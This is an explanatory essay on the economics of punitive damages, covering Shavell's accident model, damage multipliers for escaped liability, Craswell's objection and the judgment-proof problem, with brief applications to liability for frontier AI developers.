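# Punitive damages and whether liability makes firms bear the cost of the risks they create

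## How liability is meant to make a firm bear the harm it causes

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a liable party to pay on top of the victim's compensation, to punish that party or to deter it and others from similar conduct. Lawyers tend to discuss them in terms of what the defendant deserves, while economists mostly ask whether a firm's expected payments equal the harm it can expect to cause. If they do, the firm has a financial reason to be as careful as society would want. An extra award may make up some of the difference when expected payments fall short.

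Economists call the underlying problem an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision and are not compensated for it. Pollution is the standard case. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*, written for the International Monetary Fund, that a polluter weighs its own costs against its own revenue and leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourist trade lost to the smoke. Its private costs are lower than the costs to society, so it produces too much. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax the polluter by the amount of the harm. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the polluter and its neighbours might instead negotiate an agreement, though that requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs and two sides that know the same facts.

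The risk of an accident is an externality too, and bargaining handles it badly because the people an explosion will hurt next year don't know who they are. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, says that training and deploying frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of their day) creates risks that the developers do not bear, including the risk of helping terrorists build a bioweapon. Liability makes the injurer pay after the harm has happened, and the prospect of paying is supposed to change how the injurer behaves beforehand.

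### Torts and damages

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law gives a remedy. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes: to compensate, to deter and to punish. Compensatory damages serve the first purpose. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property may owe the neighbour $3,000, and a victim may also recover for losses that are harder to price, such as pain. Courts may award punitive damages in addition, but only if the conduct was especially bad.

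Compensation alone would be a weak reason to keep the liability system. In *Liability for Accidents*, Steven Shavell (2008) reports estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply. Shavell concludes that the case for liability must rest in large part on the incentives it creates to reduce risk.

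Those incentives depend on which of two rules applies. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care (also called due care). Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger and must compensate anyone hurt by the rubble or the tiger, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Negligence is the usual rule, and Anglo-American law reserves strict liability for a short list of unusually dangerous activities, including blasting, keeping wild animals, storing flammable liquids and transporting nuclear materials.

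Products liability is a smaller exception to the negligence rule than it once was. It is nominally "strict", meaning that a buyer who sues over a defective product does not have to prove that the seller was careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it has drifted back towards negligence in claims about a product's design or warnings, where the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Liability without proof of fault survives for manufacturing defects, and the same work considers it a workable option for AI.

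### The accident model

The reasoning that connects these rules to a firm's behaviour fits in one line of algebra. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a longer survey under the same title, sets it out as follows. A firm spends x on care. An accident that does harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, though each further dollar buys a smaller reduction. Society bears the cost of the care and the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability), so it wants

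x + p(x)h

to be as small as possible. Call the best level of care x₀. At that level the last dollar of care removes exactly one dollar of expected harm; in calculus, –p′(x₀)h = 1. Spending more would still prevent some accidents, but at more than they cost.

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a small numerical case, with an accident that does harm of 100.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society, and to a strictly liable injurer | Total cost to an injurer under negligence |
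|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society, even though high care would prevent more accidents. Without liability, the injurer would take no care, since care costs it money and brings it no benefit.

Suppose the injurer is a firm under strict liability and damages equal the harm, h. An accident happens with probability p(x), so the firm's expected liability is p(x)h. It also pays x for precautions, which makes its total expected cost x + p(x)h. Society wants to minimise the same sum, so a firm that minimises its own expected cost will choose x₀. The court needs to measure only the harm. It does not have to know what the precautions cost, how well they work or which of them the firm took.

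This result depends on the size of the damages. If the firm pays an amount d other than h, it minimises x + p(x)d and stops spending where –p′(x)d = 1. It spends too little on precautions if d is below h, but if d is above h, it buys precautions that cost more than they save and may give up business worth doing. Shavell therefore regards punitive damages as generally harmful, unless something else keeps the firm's expected payments below the harm.

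A negligence rule also leads the firm to spend x₀ on care if the court sets due care at that level. The firm will not spend more, because x₀ already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it is liable for any accident, and its expected cost is again x + p(x)h. That sum is never lower than x₀ + p(x₀)h, which is more than x₀ alone. In the table, the firm's cost drops from 15 to 3 when it reaches moderate care.

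The court has a harder job here because it must work out x₀ itself. Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of the loss, P, times its size, L. Juries may not weigh the three quantities that way. In the experiments reported in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025), P had an outsized influence on lay judgments of what is reasonable, often without people being aware of it. If jurors do the same in court, a precaution against a very unlikely catastrophe could seem optional to them even where B is far below P times L.

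Suppose a firm's operations have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $0.5 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $2 million a year to $1 million, so it would save society more than it costs. If the firm is strictly liable for the full harm, the precaution reduces its expected liability by the same $1 million, so the firm buys it. The firm would reject a precaution that had the same effect but cost $1.2 million a year. That is also the better outcome for society, because the precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. Under a negligence rule applied without error, the firm would also buy the $0.5 million precaution, because otherwise it would face $2 million a year in expected liability.

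Even if this firm is careless, in 98 years out of 100 it has no accident and pays nobody. Its only reason to spend the half million is to avoid a payment that it probably wouldn't have to make this year or next anyway.

These conclusions follow from a basic model in which firms weigh costs against benefits. The model leaves out legal costs and assumes that a firm treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million exactly like a certain loss of $1 million. It also assumes that victims can do little to protect themselves, which is roughly true of people in a building hit by an aeroplane. Where victims can take useful precautions, strict liability needs a defence for cases in which the victim was careless. Otherwise, victims will have no financial reason to be careful.

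### Care and the amount of activity

Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of risky activity. After the firm in the $100 million accident example buys the precaution, it still has a 1% chance of an accident each year, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. The firm pays for that harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence because the firm has taken due care. If the operation brings in $0.8 million a year before the cost of care and accidents, then under negligence the firm spends $0.5 million on the precaution, keeps $0.3 million and carries on. Society is $0.7 million a year worse off than if the operation closed, as it would under strict liability.

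Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) introduced this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity. The level of activity is socially optimal when one more unit brings a benefit equal to x₀ + p(x₀)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. Under strict liability the injurer faces that full cost. Under negligence it faces only x₀, so it engages in too much of the activity.

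For a business, liability works through the price it charges. Shavell's example in the 1980 article is a fleet of taxis whose drivers all take due care. Under negligence, their fares don't include the harm to the pedestrians they still sometimes hit, so fares are too low, people take too many rides and the taxis hit too many pedestrians. His 2002 text gives figures for a similar case. A product costs 10 to make, plus 2 for care, and each unit still causes expected harm of 3 to outsiders. In a competitive market it sells for 15 under strict liability and 12 under negligence. A customer who values it at 13 buys it at the lower price, although supplying it costs society 15.

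Courts do not find firms negligent for producing too much, though in principle they could. Shavell thinks they are right not to, because a judge would have to weigh production costs against the product's value to buyers, as a central planner would. The same difficulty affects anything else a court cannot easily observe or assess. The 2008 dictionary entry gives research and development as an example. This matters for AI because much of what makes a system safe or dangerous happens in research, before there is a product to inspect.

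The gap between the rules grows with p(x₀)h, the harm that remains after reasonable care, which is trivial for lawnmowers and large for explosives. The law roughly follows this pattern. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American doctrine, whether reasonable care can eliminate an activity's risk helps determine whether the activity deserves strict liability. But a driver who hits a pedestrian is subject to negligence in the United States and to strict liability in France and Germany, although the danger probably doesn't differ that much.

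Liability can raise prices without increasing safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other firms, which build products on it. Making the provider liable for accidents raises the return on safety spending, but it also reduces the quantity sold, which weakens the incentive to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the accident costs. In one version of the model, the provider passes its liability on through higher access fees, and its safety investment does not change.

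### Strangers and customers

Liability is less necessary when the possible victims are the firm's own customers and know the risks. Suppose the expected harm from the same product falls on the buyer, at 9 per unit without the precaution and 3 with it. A firm that skips the precaution can charge 10, but an informed buyer adds the expected harm and treats the full price as 19. A careful competitor charges 12, for a full price of 15, so the careless firm loses its customers even without a lawsuit.

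This protection fails when customers cannot tell which firms are safer. If diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell one kitchen from another, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it. No restaurant will then spend more unless liability gives it a reason to. Shavell expects buyers to be well informed about the risks of hammers and bicycles, but poorly informed about those of drugs and machines, whose workings they do not understand.

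Strangers have no such protection even in theory. A family whose house stands beside the road where a petrol tanker explodes never bought anything from the haulier, so it cannot take its business elsewhere. The same is true of the victims of a bioweapon that someone built with an AI system's help, even if the developer's paying customers are satisfied. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about frontier AI, concentrates on liability to third parties for a related reason. People have some motive to be careful when their own safety is at stake, whatever the law provides, but they lack that motive when the harm falls on others.

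### When the firm expects to pay less than the harm

The firm in the $100 million example pays for its precaution because it expects to pay the whole $100 million every time the accident happens. A firm may expect to pay less because some victims never collect damages. They may not discover who hurt them, or may find a lawsuit too expensive to bring. The harm may also exceed everything the firm owns. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists both problems among the factors that determine whether liability or direct regulation controls a risk better. Damages can also leave out part of the loss. American courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as a business's lost revenue, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In principle, damages above the measured harm can offset uncollected damages and uncounted losses, but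 they can't make a firm pay more than it has.

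## Theory: firms that escape some of their liability

Suppose the $100 million accident is a chemical leak that slowly contaminates a town's wells, and the firm pays for only one such leak in four. The other three go unpaid because nobody traces the chemical to the firm, or because the victims decide that a lawsuit would cost more than it is worth. The precaution still cuts the chance of a leak from 2% to 1% a year, which reduces the expected harm to society by $1 million a year. But it reduces the firm's expected liability only from $0.5 million a year (2% × ¼ × $100 million) to $0.25 million. That saving is less than the $0.5 million the precaution costs, so a firm that minimises its own costs won't buy it.

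If the court instead orders the firm to pay $400 million in the one case in four that succeeds, the firm's expected liability rises to $2 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it. The precaution again saves the firm $1 million a year, so the firm buys it. Of the $400 million, $100 million compensates the victims and $300 million is punitive damages.

The general rule takes one more line of algebra. Let q be the chance that a firm which has caused harm h will have to pay for it. If it then pays damages d, its expected cost is x + p(x)qd, where x is again its spending on care and p(x) the chance of an accident. Society still wants to minimise x + p(x)h. The two sums are equal if qd = h, so the right total is

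d = h/q.

Economists call 1/q the damage multiplier. Compensatory damages are h of the total, so punitive damages are h/q – h. The punitive ratio (punitive damages divided by compensatory damages) is (1 – q)/q. It is 0 when the firm is certain to pay, 1 when q is 50%, 3 when q is 25% and 99 when q is 1%.

Unlike the firm in the basic model, a risk-averse firm would rather lose $100 million for certain than face a one-in-four chance of losing $400 million. Shavell notes that damages below h/q are enough to make such a firm careful.

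### Who escapes

Shavell's examples of injurers who escape liability are a driver who flees the scene and a firm that emits an untraceable pollutant. Some firms hide what they did. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, mentions BMW, which repainted cars to look new and did not tell the buyers. Other firms escape liability because each victim loses too little to sue.

In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), two guests sued after being bitten by bedbugs at a Chicago Motel 6 that had rented out infested rooms for months. The jury awarded each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. The hotel's owners objected that the US Supreme Court had discouraged such high ratios of punitive damages to compensation. Judge Richard Posner upheld the award, partly because most bitten guests would never sue. He reasoned that a wrongdoer who gets caught half the time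 should pay double. By that reasoning, the total award, about 38 times the compensation, would be right if one bitten guest in 38 sued.

### From Bentham to Polinsky and Shavell

The idea began in writing about crime. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds an early version in Cesare Beccaria's eighteenth-century treatise on crimes and punishments and a more explicit one in Jeremy Bentham. It was then little used until 1968, when the economist Gary Becker modelled a criminal who weights the penalty by the chance of receiving it. Robert Cooter was among the scholars who applied the principle to tort law in the 1980s, in articles including *Punitive Damages for Deterrence* (1989).

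Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give the fullest treatment in *Punitive Damages*. They conclude that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If a refinery explodes and its owner is sure to pay for all the harm, punitive damages would deter too much. The case for them is stronger when a firm's product gives a few thousand people a disease with many possible causes, because the firm is more likely to escape liability.

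The formula includes only the harm and the firm's chance of having to pay for it, so it leaves out the reprehensibility of the conduct and the defendant's wealth, both of which American courts consider. If two firms each do $100 million of harm with a one-in-four chance of paying, the multiplier is four for both, even if one made an honest mistake and the other's managers knowingly disregarded the danger. Calandrillo accepts this and would make even a morally innocent hotel owner pay multiplied damages for the bedbugs. Wealth doesn't matter because a precaution that saves $1 million in expected liability is worth $1 million to both a large firm and a small one, provided that both could pay the damages.

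Blameworthy conduct sometimes also makes a firm more likely to escape liability. A firm that hides a defect behaves worse than one that doesn't, and is less likely to be caught, so a jury that punishes the hiding may award close to what the formula gives without trying to apply it. But when a drunken captain runs an oil tanker aground, the conduct is outrageous and the accident is hard to hide, so the firm is unlikely to escape liability.

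Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) offers a different defence of the courts' interest in blame. Damages of h/q work like a price for the harm a firm does, so the amount has to be right, whereas a sanction works like a prohibition. If courts reserve a penalty for recklessness or gross negligence, and never impose it by mistake on a firm that took sensible care, they can make it as large as they like without leading sensible firms to take excessive care. The argument depends heavily on courts never making that mistake, because the size of the penalty matters again once a careful firm thinks a jury might call it reckless.

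Polinsky and Shavell allow one other deterrence reason for punitive damages, which applies even to people who never escape liability. Someone who smashes a neighbour's windows out of spite may value the enjoyment at more than the glass costs, so having to pay compensation won't stop him. Many people would say that society should give his enjoyment no weight. Shavell disagrees in his 2002 text, saying that he sees no principled way of deciding which pleasures count. The argument hardly applies to a firm that skimps on safety to save money, because the saving is a real benefit to be weighed against the harm.

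They also doubt the case for using punitive damages to punish corporations. The award often falls on shareholders and customers, while the employees who made the decision may be no worse off because of it. This is an objection to retribution, and it does little to weaken the case for the multiplier. Shareholders who stand to lose $400 million have a reason to want the firm to take the precaution, whether or not they deserve the loss.

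### Losses that the law leaves out

Even a firm that is held liable every time may pay too little, because courts leave some losses out of compensation. Suppose a court can count only half the harm from the contaminated wells. It awards $50 million in compensation, so it needs $350 million in punitive damages to reach the $400 million that the formula requires. The ratio of punitive damages to compensation rises from 3 to 7, although the harm and the chance of escape haven't changed. If s is the share of the harm that compensation covers, the ratio is 1/(qs) – 1.

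The omitted losses can be large. When a young child dies, American and English courts award the parents little or nothing for grief, and their financial loss is often small too, so Shavell wonders whether toy manufacturers have enough reason to prevent fatal accidents. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, maritime law limited compensation to people whom the oil had directly and physically harmed. Calandrillo argues that punitive damages should cover the economic and emotional losses of everyone else, and he calls damages used this way "quasi-compensatory".

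Courts also tend to excuse injurers from liability for harms they could not reasonably have foreseen. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a man boarding a train dropped a package of fireworks, and the explosion knocked over a scale some distance away, injuring a woman on the platform. Shavell finds no good reason, in terms of incentives, to excuse injurers because an accident was improbable. Any accident, even a car hitting a neighbour's fence, is improbable if described in enough detail, such as the time of day and which pickets broke. Expected harm is the sum of the expected harms from many individually unlikely accidents, so a firm that pays for none of them pays for much less harm than it causes.

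In one of his examples, an accident has a 10% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. The harm is 100 in 80% of accidents and 500 in the other 20%, so the expected harm is 18. If courts limit damages to the typical 100, expected liability is only 10, and the injurer will not spend 12 on a precaution that would eliminate the risk. A statutory cap on damages would have the same effect.

Higher damages in the ordinary cases can close this gap. If the injurer paid 180 for every accident, whatever the harm, its expected liability would return to 18. But it would then have no reason to spend money on making accidents less severe, since it would pay the same for a harm of 500 as for a harm of 100. This is a serious defect for a firm whose worst accident is far worse than its usual one. Containment walls and emergency shutdown systems matter most in the worst accidents, but the firm would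 pay no less when they reduced the harm.

There may be less to correct if the firm never thought of the accident. People sort the possible consequences of their actions into a manageable number of categories, and liability for a consequence outside those categories cannot affect what they do. Shavell accepts this but does not think it justifies a general exemption, because firms could pretend not to have foreseen dangers they had considered, and they would have less reason to look for new ones.

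Punitive damages don't help when the victim cannot win the case, because there is no award to multiply. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If a town would have had 100 cases of a cancer anyway and has 140 because of a factory's emissions, the chance that the factory caused any one patient's cancer is 40 in 140, or about 29%. Without better evidence, all 140 patients would lose, and the factory would pay nothing for the 40 cancers it caused.

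The same threshold can also make a factory pay too much. If its emissions bring the number of cancer cases to 250, there is a 60% chance that it caused any given patient's cancer. All 250 patients can then win, although the factory caused only 150 of the cancers. Shavell shows that charging firms for harm they did not cause can lead them to spend too much on precautions. In his example, a firm's pollution does $100,000 of damage to house paint and the sun does another $80,000. If the firm has to pay for both, it will spend up to $180,000 on a scrubber that prevents only $100,000 of damage. A rule that charged the factory for its share of the risk to each patient, 29% in one town and 60% in the other, would make it pay the right amount on average in both.

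More basically, punitive damages may be the wrong way to cover any of these losses, because a court that can estimate an omitted loss well enough to add it to a punitive award could usually compensate for it directly. For losses that are hard to measure, such as pain, Shavell would rather courts use simple tables or formulas than leave them out of compensation. Punitive damages make most sense where the law forbids compensation, as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

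### When damages are too high

Calandrillo uses oil tankers to show what happens if a court awards punitive damages against a company that had no chance of escaping liability. A spill causes $100 of harm. The company can build ships with one, two or three hulls, and the product costs $20 before any spending on safety. In the last column of the table, the company also faces $1,000 in punitive damages for every spill.

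| Hull | Cost of care | Chance of a spill | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $0 | 10% | $30 | $130 |
| Double | $4 | 3% | $27 | $57 |
| Triple | $10 | 2% | $32 | $52 |

Double hulls are best for society, but the company builds triple hulls and charges $52. Four possible customers value the product at $60, $50, $40 and $25, so only the first buys it. With double hulls, the product would cost society $27, and selling it to the three customers who value it at more than that would produce a net gain of $69. With triple hulls and one customer, the net gain is $28.

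The same $1,000 would be exactly right if the company paid for only one spill in eleven. Everything therefore depends on q, and q is hard to observe. The harms that nobody traced to the firm leave no court record, so a jury sees the case in front of it and has to guess how many others there were. (Whether jurors can apply the formula even when someone gives them q is a separate problem.)

If the court misjudges the chance that a firm will be held liable, the firm's expected payment for each accident is the harm multiplied by the true chance and divided by the estimated one. If the true chance is a quarter but the court estimates a tenth, it awards $1 billion for the $100 million of harm from the contaminated wells. The firm would be willing to spend up to $2.5 million a year on a precaution that saves society $1 million a year. An error of a given size distorts the award most when the firm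 is likely to escape liability. Mistaking a 2% chance for a 1% chance, for example, raises the multiplier from 50 to 100.

However, a court that awards only compensation is also making an estimate, because it is treating q as one. If the true chance is a quarter, the firm then expects to pay for 25% of the harm it does. If the court instead guesses a third and applies a multiplier of three, the firm expects to pay for 75%. Any guess between one in seven and certainty would, in this example, bring the firm's expected payments closer to the harm than no multiplier would. Uncertainty about q is a reason to use moderate multipliers and to be careful with very large ones, but it doesn't justify refusing them to every plaintiff.

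### Craswell's objection

The formula treats q as fixed, but a firm that behaves better is often less likely to have to pay, because regulators leave it alone or because it has a more convincing defense in court. Craswell's article shows that this changes the result greatly.

In his example, a firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of harm. A precaution would reduce the harm to $5 million, so it is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm skips the precaution, it has a 25% chance of paying for a leak. The table shows what happens as its chance of paying after taking the precaution falls.

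| Chance of paying after taking the precaution | Firm's saving with ordinary damages | Fixed multiplier that makes the saving $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 |

The standard formula is right only in the top row. In the 10% row, ordinary compensation gives the firm the right incentive even though it escapes liability most of the time, because being careful both reduces the harm it might pay for and makes it less likely to pay. A fixed multiplier of four would raise the firm's saving from the precaution to $40,000, four times what the precaution is worth. In the bottom row, even ordinary damages are too high.

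A court can still reach the right result by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant. In the 10% row, the careless firm would pay four times the harm, or $24 million, and the careful firm would pay ten times the harm, or $50 million. Few people would think it just to charge the careful firm about twice as much, and hardly any legal system tries to set a separate multiplier for each defendant. American antitrust law triples damages for everyone, and most civil cases have no multiplier. Craswell concludes that the multiplier is almost never necessary, because a court can usually find another adjustment that works as well, such as a stricter standard of care. He thinks it may still be the best choice in a fairly small set of cases.

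His examples concern the incentive to take a precaution, and his result is weaker for how much of an activity a firm undertakes. The careful firm in the 10% row causes expected harm of $50,000 and expects to pay $5,000. It takes the right amount of care, but it sells too much because the price of its product leaves out nine-tenths of the harm. Only an expected payment of the full $50,000 would correct the overselling.

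The chance of paying may also rise when a firm tries to be safer. Shavell points out that research into a product's dangers can create the evidence that a court later uses to find the firm at fault. If taking the precaution in Craswell's example raised the chance of paying from 25% to 30%, the firm would expect to pay $15,000 with or without it. No fixed multiplier could help, because it would be multiplying a saving of zero. How q responds to a firm's conduct is a question of fact, and the answer will differ by industry. Where q depends mainly on the science of tracing a chemical to its source, the original formula works well.

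### Negligence

The case for a multiplier is weaker under negligence than under strict liability. A strictly liable firm pays for accidents even after it takes the precaution, so in the contaminated-wells example the precaution saves it q × $1 million a year. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care stops paying, so it saves q × $2 million. Since the precaution costs $0.5 million, a strictly liable firm takes it only if q, the chance of paying, is at least a half, while under negligence a quarter is enough. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002) describes this as a multiplier already built into the rule, and suggests that the damages needed to secure reasonable care may sometimes be less than the harm.

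The built-in multiplier exists because the negligent firm pays for some accidents that would have happened anyway. Half its leaks would have occurred even with the precaution. If courts could identify those leaks and excuse the firm from paying for them, its saving would fall back to q × $1 million. Craswell notes that courts usually can't, since the most a firm can show is that a similar accident might have happened.

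Mistakes by courts can push firms toward too much care. Shavell gives an example with a loss of 100 in which moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10% chance of an accident, while high care costs 5 and leaves a 9% chance. Moderate care is best for society. But if courts mistake moderate care for no care a third of the time, and high care for no care only 5% of the time, the firm's expected cost is 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care. The firm therefore chooses high care, even though damages are no more than the harm. Multiplying damages would strengthen this incentive. Fear of a mistaken verdict can thus offset some of the effect of escaping liability, though how much is unknown.

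A multiplier does nothing about the excess activity that negligence allows, because a firm that courts correctly find careful has no damages to multiply.

### Lawsuits and publicity

In Becker's model the state decides how hard to look for offenders, but in tort law victims decide whether to sue, and they are more likely to do so if the award is larger. In Hylton and Miceli's example, one victim in ten sues, so the formula multiplies damages by ten. If the prospect of tenfold damages then leads all ten to sue, the firm pays ten times the harm.

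They calculate the multiplier that would give injurers the right incentive under strict liability, taking this response into account. It equals the victims' total loss, including what they spend on litigation, divided by the part of the loss for which somebody sues. Because a larger multiplier leads more victims to sue, the multiplier and that part of the loss have to be solved for together. Using RAND Corporation figures on American litigation and accidents in the 1980s, they estimate a multiplier of roughly two for the tort system as a whole and about two for car accidents. They find no strong case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. They call the estimates preliminary, and an average over the whole system is also a poor guide to the right multiplier for a firm that is unusually good at escaping liability.

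Lawsuits use up resources, so giving injurers the right incentive to take care can cost more than it saves. In another of their examples, an injurer can spend $20 to cut the chance of a $100 loss from 75% to 25%, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims never sue, the injurer takes no care and the expected cost to society is $75. If they sue whenever they are hurt, the injurer takes care, but the expected cost is slightly higher, at $75.50, because there is still a 25% chance of a loss and of the two sides spending $122 on litigation. The court would have to raise damages from $100 to $161 to make the injurer bear every cost it creates, but to minimise the total cost it would have to lower them until suing was no longer worthwhile.

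Hylton and Miceli prove that in their model the multiplier that minimises total costs, including litigation, is always smaller than the one that makes injurers bear all the costs. In their simulations the cost-minimising multiplier rarely rises much above two, and it falls towards zero as lawsuits become expensive relative to the harm. The choice between the two multipliers is partly moral, as they acknowledge, because the smaller one lowers total costs by letting some injurers hurt people without paying. Their argument is strongest for small losses, because when a single accident does $100 million of harm, the lawyers' fees are unlikely to outweigh the value of preventing it.

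Publicity also affects how large the award should be, because news of a large verdict can drive away a firm's customers and alert other victims. If the firm in the contaminated-wells example expects to lose $60 million in profits whenever a court finds against it, the right award falls from $400 million to $340 million. If the harm falls equally on four towns and the first to sue wins four times its own $25 million loss, that one award covers all the harm. If publicity then leads the other three towns to sue and they win just ordinary compensation, the firm will pay $175 million for $100 million of harm. The first court ought to allow for later cases, or later courts ought to deduct what the firm has already paid.

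The deduction for lost customers will often be small when, as with the contaminated wells, the victims are strangers to the firm.

A multiplier also raises the amount the firm must be able to pay. If the firm that contaminated the wells has $150 million in assets, it can compensate the victims in full but can pay less than half of a $400 million award. With a one-in-four chance of having to pay, its expected liability for each leak that causes $100 million in harm is at most $37.5 million, however large the multiplier.

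## Theory: harm larger than the firm can pay

Suppose the firm in the $100 million example is held liable for every accident it causes but is worth only $40 million. The precaution that costs $0.5 million a year still cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, which saves society $1 million a year. But the firm can lose at most $40 million in an accident, so the precaution reduces its expected liability only from $0.8 million a year to $0.4 million. That saving of $0.4 million is less than the precaution costs, so the firm skips it.

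A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applies the term to anyone whose assets are less than the harm, not only to those with nothing to seize. His examples include hotel fires, drugs with adverse side effects and releases of radioactive material, where the harm could exceed the assets of even large companies. J. S. Summers had analysed how being judgment-proof affects the care a party takes in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983). Shavell extended the analysis to liability insurance and the decision whether to engage in the activity at all.

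Write y for the firm's assets, and suppose y is less than the harm h. Under strict liability the firm minimises

x + p(x)y

where society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. The firm therefore stops spending on care where –p′(x)y = 1. Since each further dollar of care buys a smaller reduction in risk, a firm with a smaller y stops sooner. Shavell shows that care rises with the injurer's assets, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all. In the $100 million example, the firm would need assets of at least $50 million before the precaution paid for itself.

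Limited assets also encourage firms to do too much of a risky activity. Suppose the operation earns $1 million a year before the cost of care and accidents. Even with the precaution, those costs are $1.5 million a year, so society would be better off without the operation. The $40 million firm keeps it open without the precaution because it expects to pay only $0.8 million a year in damages. The firm makes $0.2 million a year, while society loses $1 million. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

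A legal limit on damages can put a rich firm in the same position as one that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* cites the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which capped the liability of an onshore facility at $350 million. Where such a cap applies, an oil company worth many billions has no more reason to prevent a $2 billion spill than a $350 million one.

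### Why a larger award does not help

Whether a court adds $100 million or $1 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million of compensation, a firm with $40 million in assets still loses $40 million. Its expected liability remains $0.8 million a year without the precaution and $0.4 million with it, so the firm still skips the precaution.

A much richer firm could pay any award but escapes liability for 60% of its accidents. With ordinary damages, it expects to pay $40 million for each $100 million accident, the same as the poorer firm, so in this simple model it takes the same care. Early writers therefore treated escape and insolvency as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate them because escape reduces liability by a proportion, while insolvency caps it. If the court multiplies damages by 2.5, the richer firm's expected payment for each accident rises to the full $100 million,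 while the poorer firm's stays at $40 million.

Punitive damages can therefore make up for cases in which a firm escapes liability, but they can make up for insolvency only if courts impose them for some other harm, when the firm can pay. They must also give the firm a reason to take the precautions that would prevent the larger harm. Heavy damages for warehouse thefts, for example, would lead a firm to buy better locks but would not make its reactor less likely to melt down.

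### A trillion-dollar harm

Large firms can be judgment-proof too. For example, a firm might be able to pay $100 billion and sell a product with a 0.2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the firm's expected liability is 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million. A precaution that costs $500 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster would reduce expected harm by $1 billion a year but the firm's expected liability by only $100 million.

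This firm has 2,500 times the assets of the $40 million firm but less reason to be careful relative to the danger, because its assets equal only a tenth of the harm it could cause, while the smaller firm's equaled two-fifths. It will buy a precaution against the disaster only if each dollar spent prevents at least ten dollars of expected harm. It would need assets of $500 billion for the $500 million precaution to be worth buying. An award of $3 trillion would not change its decision, because it cannot lose more than its assets.

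*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) describes the danger from advanced AI systems as an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, because neither the developers nor their insurers could pay for the worst outcomes.

### Charging more for smaller accidents

The same carelessness often causes accidents of different sizes. If a firm can pay for the small ones, a court can award damages greater than the harm in those cases to make up for what the firm cannot pay in the large ones. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) traces this use of punitive damages to *Noncompensatory Damages and Potential Insolvency* (Boyd and Ingberman, 1994).

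Suppose 80% of the $40 million firm's accidents do $10 million of harm and the other 20% do $100 million. The average harm is $28 million. With ordinary damages, the firm pays $10 million for a small accident and its full $40 million for a large one, an average of $16 million. If courts charged $25 million for each small accident, the average payment would rise to $28 million and the firm would take the right amount of care. The extra $15 million is punitive damages, although the firm may have done nothing to hide the accident and had no chance of escaping liability for it.

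The method works fully only if the firm's assets are at least as large as the average harm. If the large accidents did $200 million of harm, the average would be $48 million, and a court that took all $40 million of the firm's assets every time would still charge too little. The firm would nevertheless take more care than it would under ordinary damages. The same reasoning underlies proposals to charge AI developers for near misses, meaning harms that are small enough for the developer to pay for but show that a far larger one was possible.

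Under this approach, a firm worth $100 million or more should owe no punitive damages, because it can pay for both sizes of accident in the first example. The poorer firm should owe $15 million for the same small accident. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest call this an "undeep-pocket rule". They doubt that courts could apply it, because a court would need to know the firm's assets and the full range of harms the firm might have caused, as well as the harm it did cause.

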